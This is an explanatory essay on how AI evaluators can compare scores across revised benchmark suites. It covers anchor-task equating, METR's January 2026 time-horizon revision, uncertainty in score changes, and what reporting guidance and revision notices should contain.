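Examination boards have to compare students who took different versions of a test. They can put some of the same questions, called anchors, in both versions. If the second group does better on the anchors, it is probably stronger. The board can then separate the groups' difference in ability from the tests' difference in difficulty, a process called equating.

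An evaluator can use unchanged tasks in the same way to estimate a withdrawn model's score. In this invented example, the two suites have 100 tasks each and share 40.

| | Old suite | New suite | 40 shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (withdrawn) | 60% | Cannot be run | 50% |
| Model B | Not run | 60% | 70% |

Both models have a published score of 60%, but B did better on the shared tasks, so the new suite must be harder. To estimate A's score on the new suite, the evaluator can convert the percentages to log-odds, L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and assume that the gap between the two models is the same on all tasks:

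L(A, new) = L(B, new) − [L(B, shared) − L(A, shared)] = 0.41 − [0.85 − 0] = −0.44.

This corresponds to a score of about 39%. The estimate is rough because, with one run per task, random variation on the 40 shared tasks alone gives a 95% range of about 20% to 62%. More runs and more shared tasks would narrow this range. METR had many more shared tasks in January, when it kept 102 unchanged.

AI evaluators can also do something that examiners can't. A student who takes a second test may remember the first, but a model can take both versions with no memory of the other. The models that METR scored on both suites can therefore serve as anchors themselves. Matching the average and spread of the logarithms of their old and new horizons, a standard method of linear equating, gives

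new horizon ≈ 58 × (old horizon / 58)^1.27,

with both horizons in minutes. Models below 58 minutes move down and those above it move up.

This formula comes from the seven models in METR's announcement. Wikipedia's copy of METR's data has new scores for other models, so the formula can be tested on three models outside those seven.

| Model | Old horizon | Predicted new horizon | Actual new horizon |
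|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 min | 4 min | 3 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 min | 137 min | 101 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 233 min | 237 min |

The prediction for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is almost exact, but the predicted change for Claude Opus 4.1 is in the wrong direction. It would have placed Claude Opus 4.1 ahead of o3, but the model scored below o3 in METR's re-run. An estimate like this might be good enough for a long trend line if the evaluator clearly labels it as an estimate, but not for ranking two similar models.

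The formula also fails outside the range of its anchors. It would cut a horizon of three seconds, METR's rough figure for GPT-2, to less than half a second. The January revision doesn't justify that cut, because METR didn't expand its set of very short tasks. Withdrawn models tend to be the oldest and weakest, so an evaluator often can't estimate their revised scores from newer anchors.

AI evaluations also differ from school tests in other ways. Examiners try to make each version equally hard and to measure the same skills, but AI evaluators add harder tasks on purpose. Exam boards usually have results from thousands of students, while METR's published comparison had seven models. Equating also assumes that one conversion is right for everyone. METR's change of software moved the horizons of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in opposite directions on the old tasks, so no single conversion would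 have been right for both.

Anchor tasks can also leak into training data. A newer model might then do well on them because it has seen them before, which would make the new suite look harder than it is. Evaluators should keep anchor tasks private and check whether any have become unusually easy for recent models.

### Guidance on reporting

Governments have begun to write guidance on AI evaluations, but much of it concerns simpler tests than METR's. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, intended to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. It invited comments until 31 March 2026.

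In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that does not cover the interpretation of results or the evaluation of AI agents. NAAIMES (2026) notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and test environments. It refers readers to the NIST draft and a METR protocol for those questions. Changes in software and budget have moved scores most on agent tests.

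A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, describes a statistical method that could help with revisions. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analyzed the results with a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's accuracy. An evaluator that knows how hard the old and new questions are can better judge whether a score changed because the test became easier.

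Zhu and colleagues ask evaluators to report the version of every part of a test: the benchmark, tasks, scaffold, environment, grader and the interface used to call the model. They also ask for the budget, the scoring rules and the policy on retrying failed runs. Readers could then often tell that two scores are not comparable, even if the evaluator has published no warning.

Liu recommends reporting the share of runs that the grader examined. A score reported as "30%, with 51% graded" would have exposed HAL's problem immediately. Liu also wants evaluators to publish a task-by-task list of changes whenever they regrade old results. Each downloadable dataset should, in Liu's view, include a list of known errors, because a warning on a website doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the data.

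For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading each estimate alongside plots showing how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially when evaluators add longer tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics and a section on robustness checks. Publishing such checks for the old and new task suites would help readers see whether a revision has changed the scale itself.

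### What a revision notice should contain

The table lists what a notice should include. The example is METR's January announcement, one of the most complete published so far.

| Part of the notice | What to report | METR, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The change | Each change separately, with a date and a new version number | Number of tasks added, removed and edited; new software |
| Models | Which ones were regraded, refitted or re-run, and why others were not | 14 of 33 re-run; general reasons for leaving out the rest |
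| Scores | Old and new values together, with the uncertainty in the change | Both values for seven models, with separate intervals |
| Rankings | Every pair that swapped places | Not reported |
| Trend | Old and new growth rates for the same set of models | Three periods, with slightly different sets of models |
| Earlier claims | Which conclusions still hold, need rechecking or should be withdrawn | New growth rates, but no review of past risk assessments |

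If several things changed at once, the notice should state how much each contributed to the change in scores. It should also give a score for every model, even if the chart shows only the leaders. When τ²-bench's maintainers corrected the grading of its banking tasks, they published the full leaderboard from before and after the correction. Liu could then calculate that four of 136 pairs of systems had swapped places and that Gemini 3 Flash had risen from ninth to a tie for fifth. The same project had earlier changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks without warning that old scores were no longer comparable. Regrading old records under those criteria changed scores by −7 to +2.5 points.

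The uncertainty in a change differs from the uncertainty in either score. To estimate the uncertainty in the change, the evaluator can resample the tasks many times, using the same draw of shared tasks for both versions, and record the ratio of the new score to the old one each time. The middle 95% of those ratios is a paired interval.

Suppose a horizon rises from 100 minutes to 150, and each score has a 95% interval from a little under half the estimate to a little over double. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, the 95% interval for the true change would be 0.5 to 4.5 times the old horizon. If most of the tasks are the same and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the interval narrows to 1.06 to 2.1 times. In that case the horizon has almost certainly risen, even though the two scores' separate intervals overlap heavily.

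The list of earlier claims takes the most judgement, and evaluators are best placed to write it because they know what their scores were used for. In January, METR could have said that its finding of exponential growth still held, that growth since 2023 now looked faster, and that its six-month forecast for OpenAI's models needed recalculating. It could also have added a dated note to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, where readers of the original forecast would see it.
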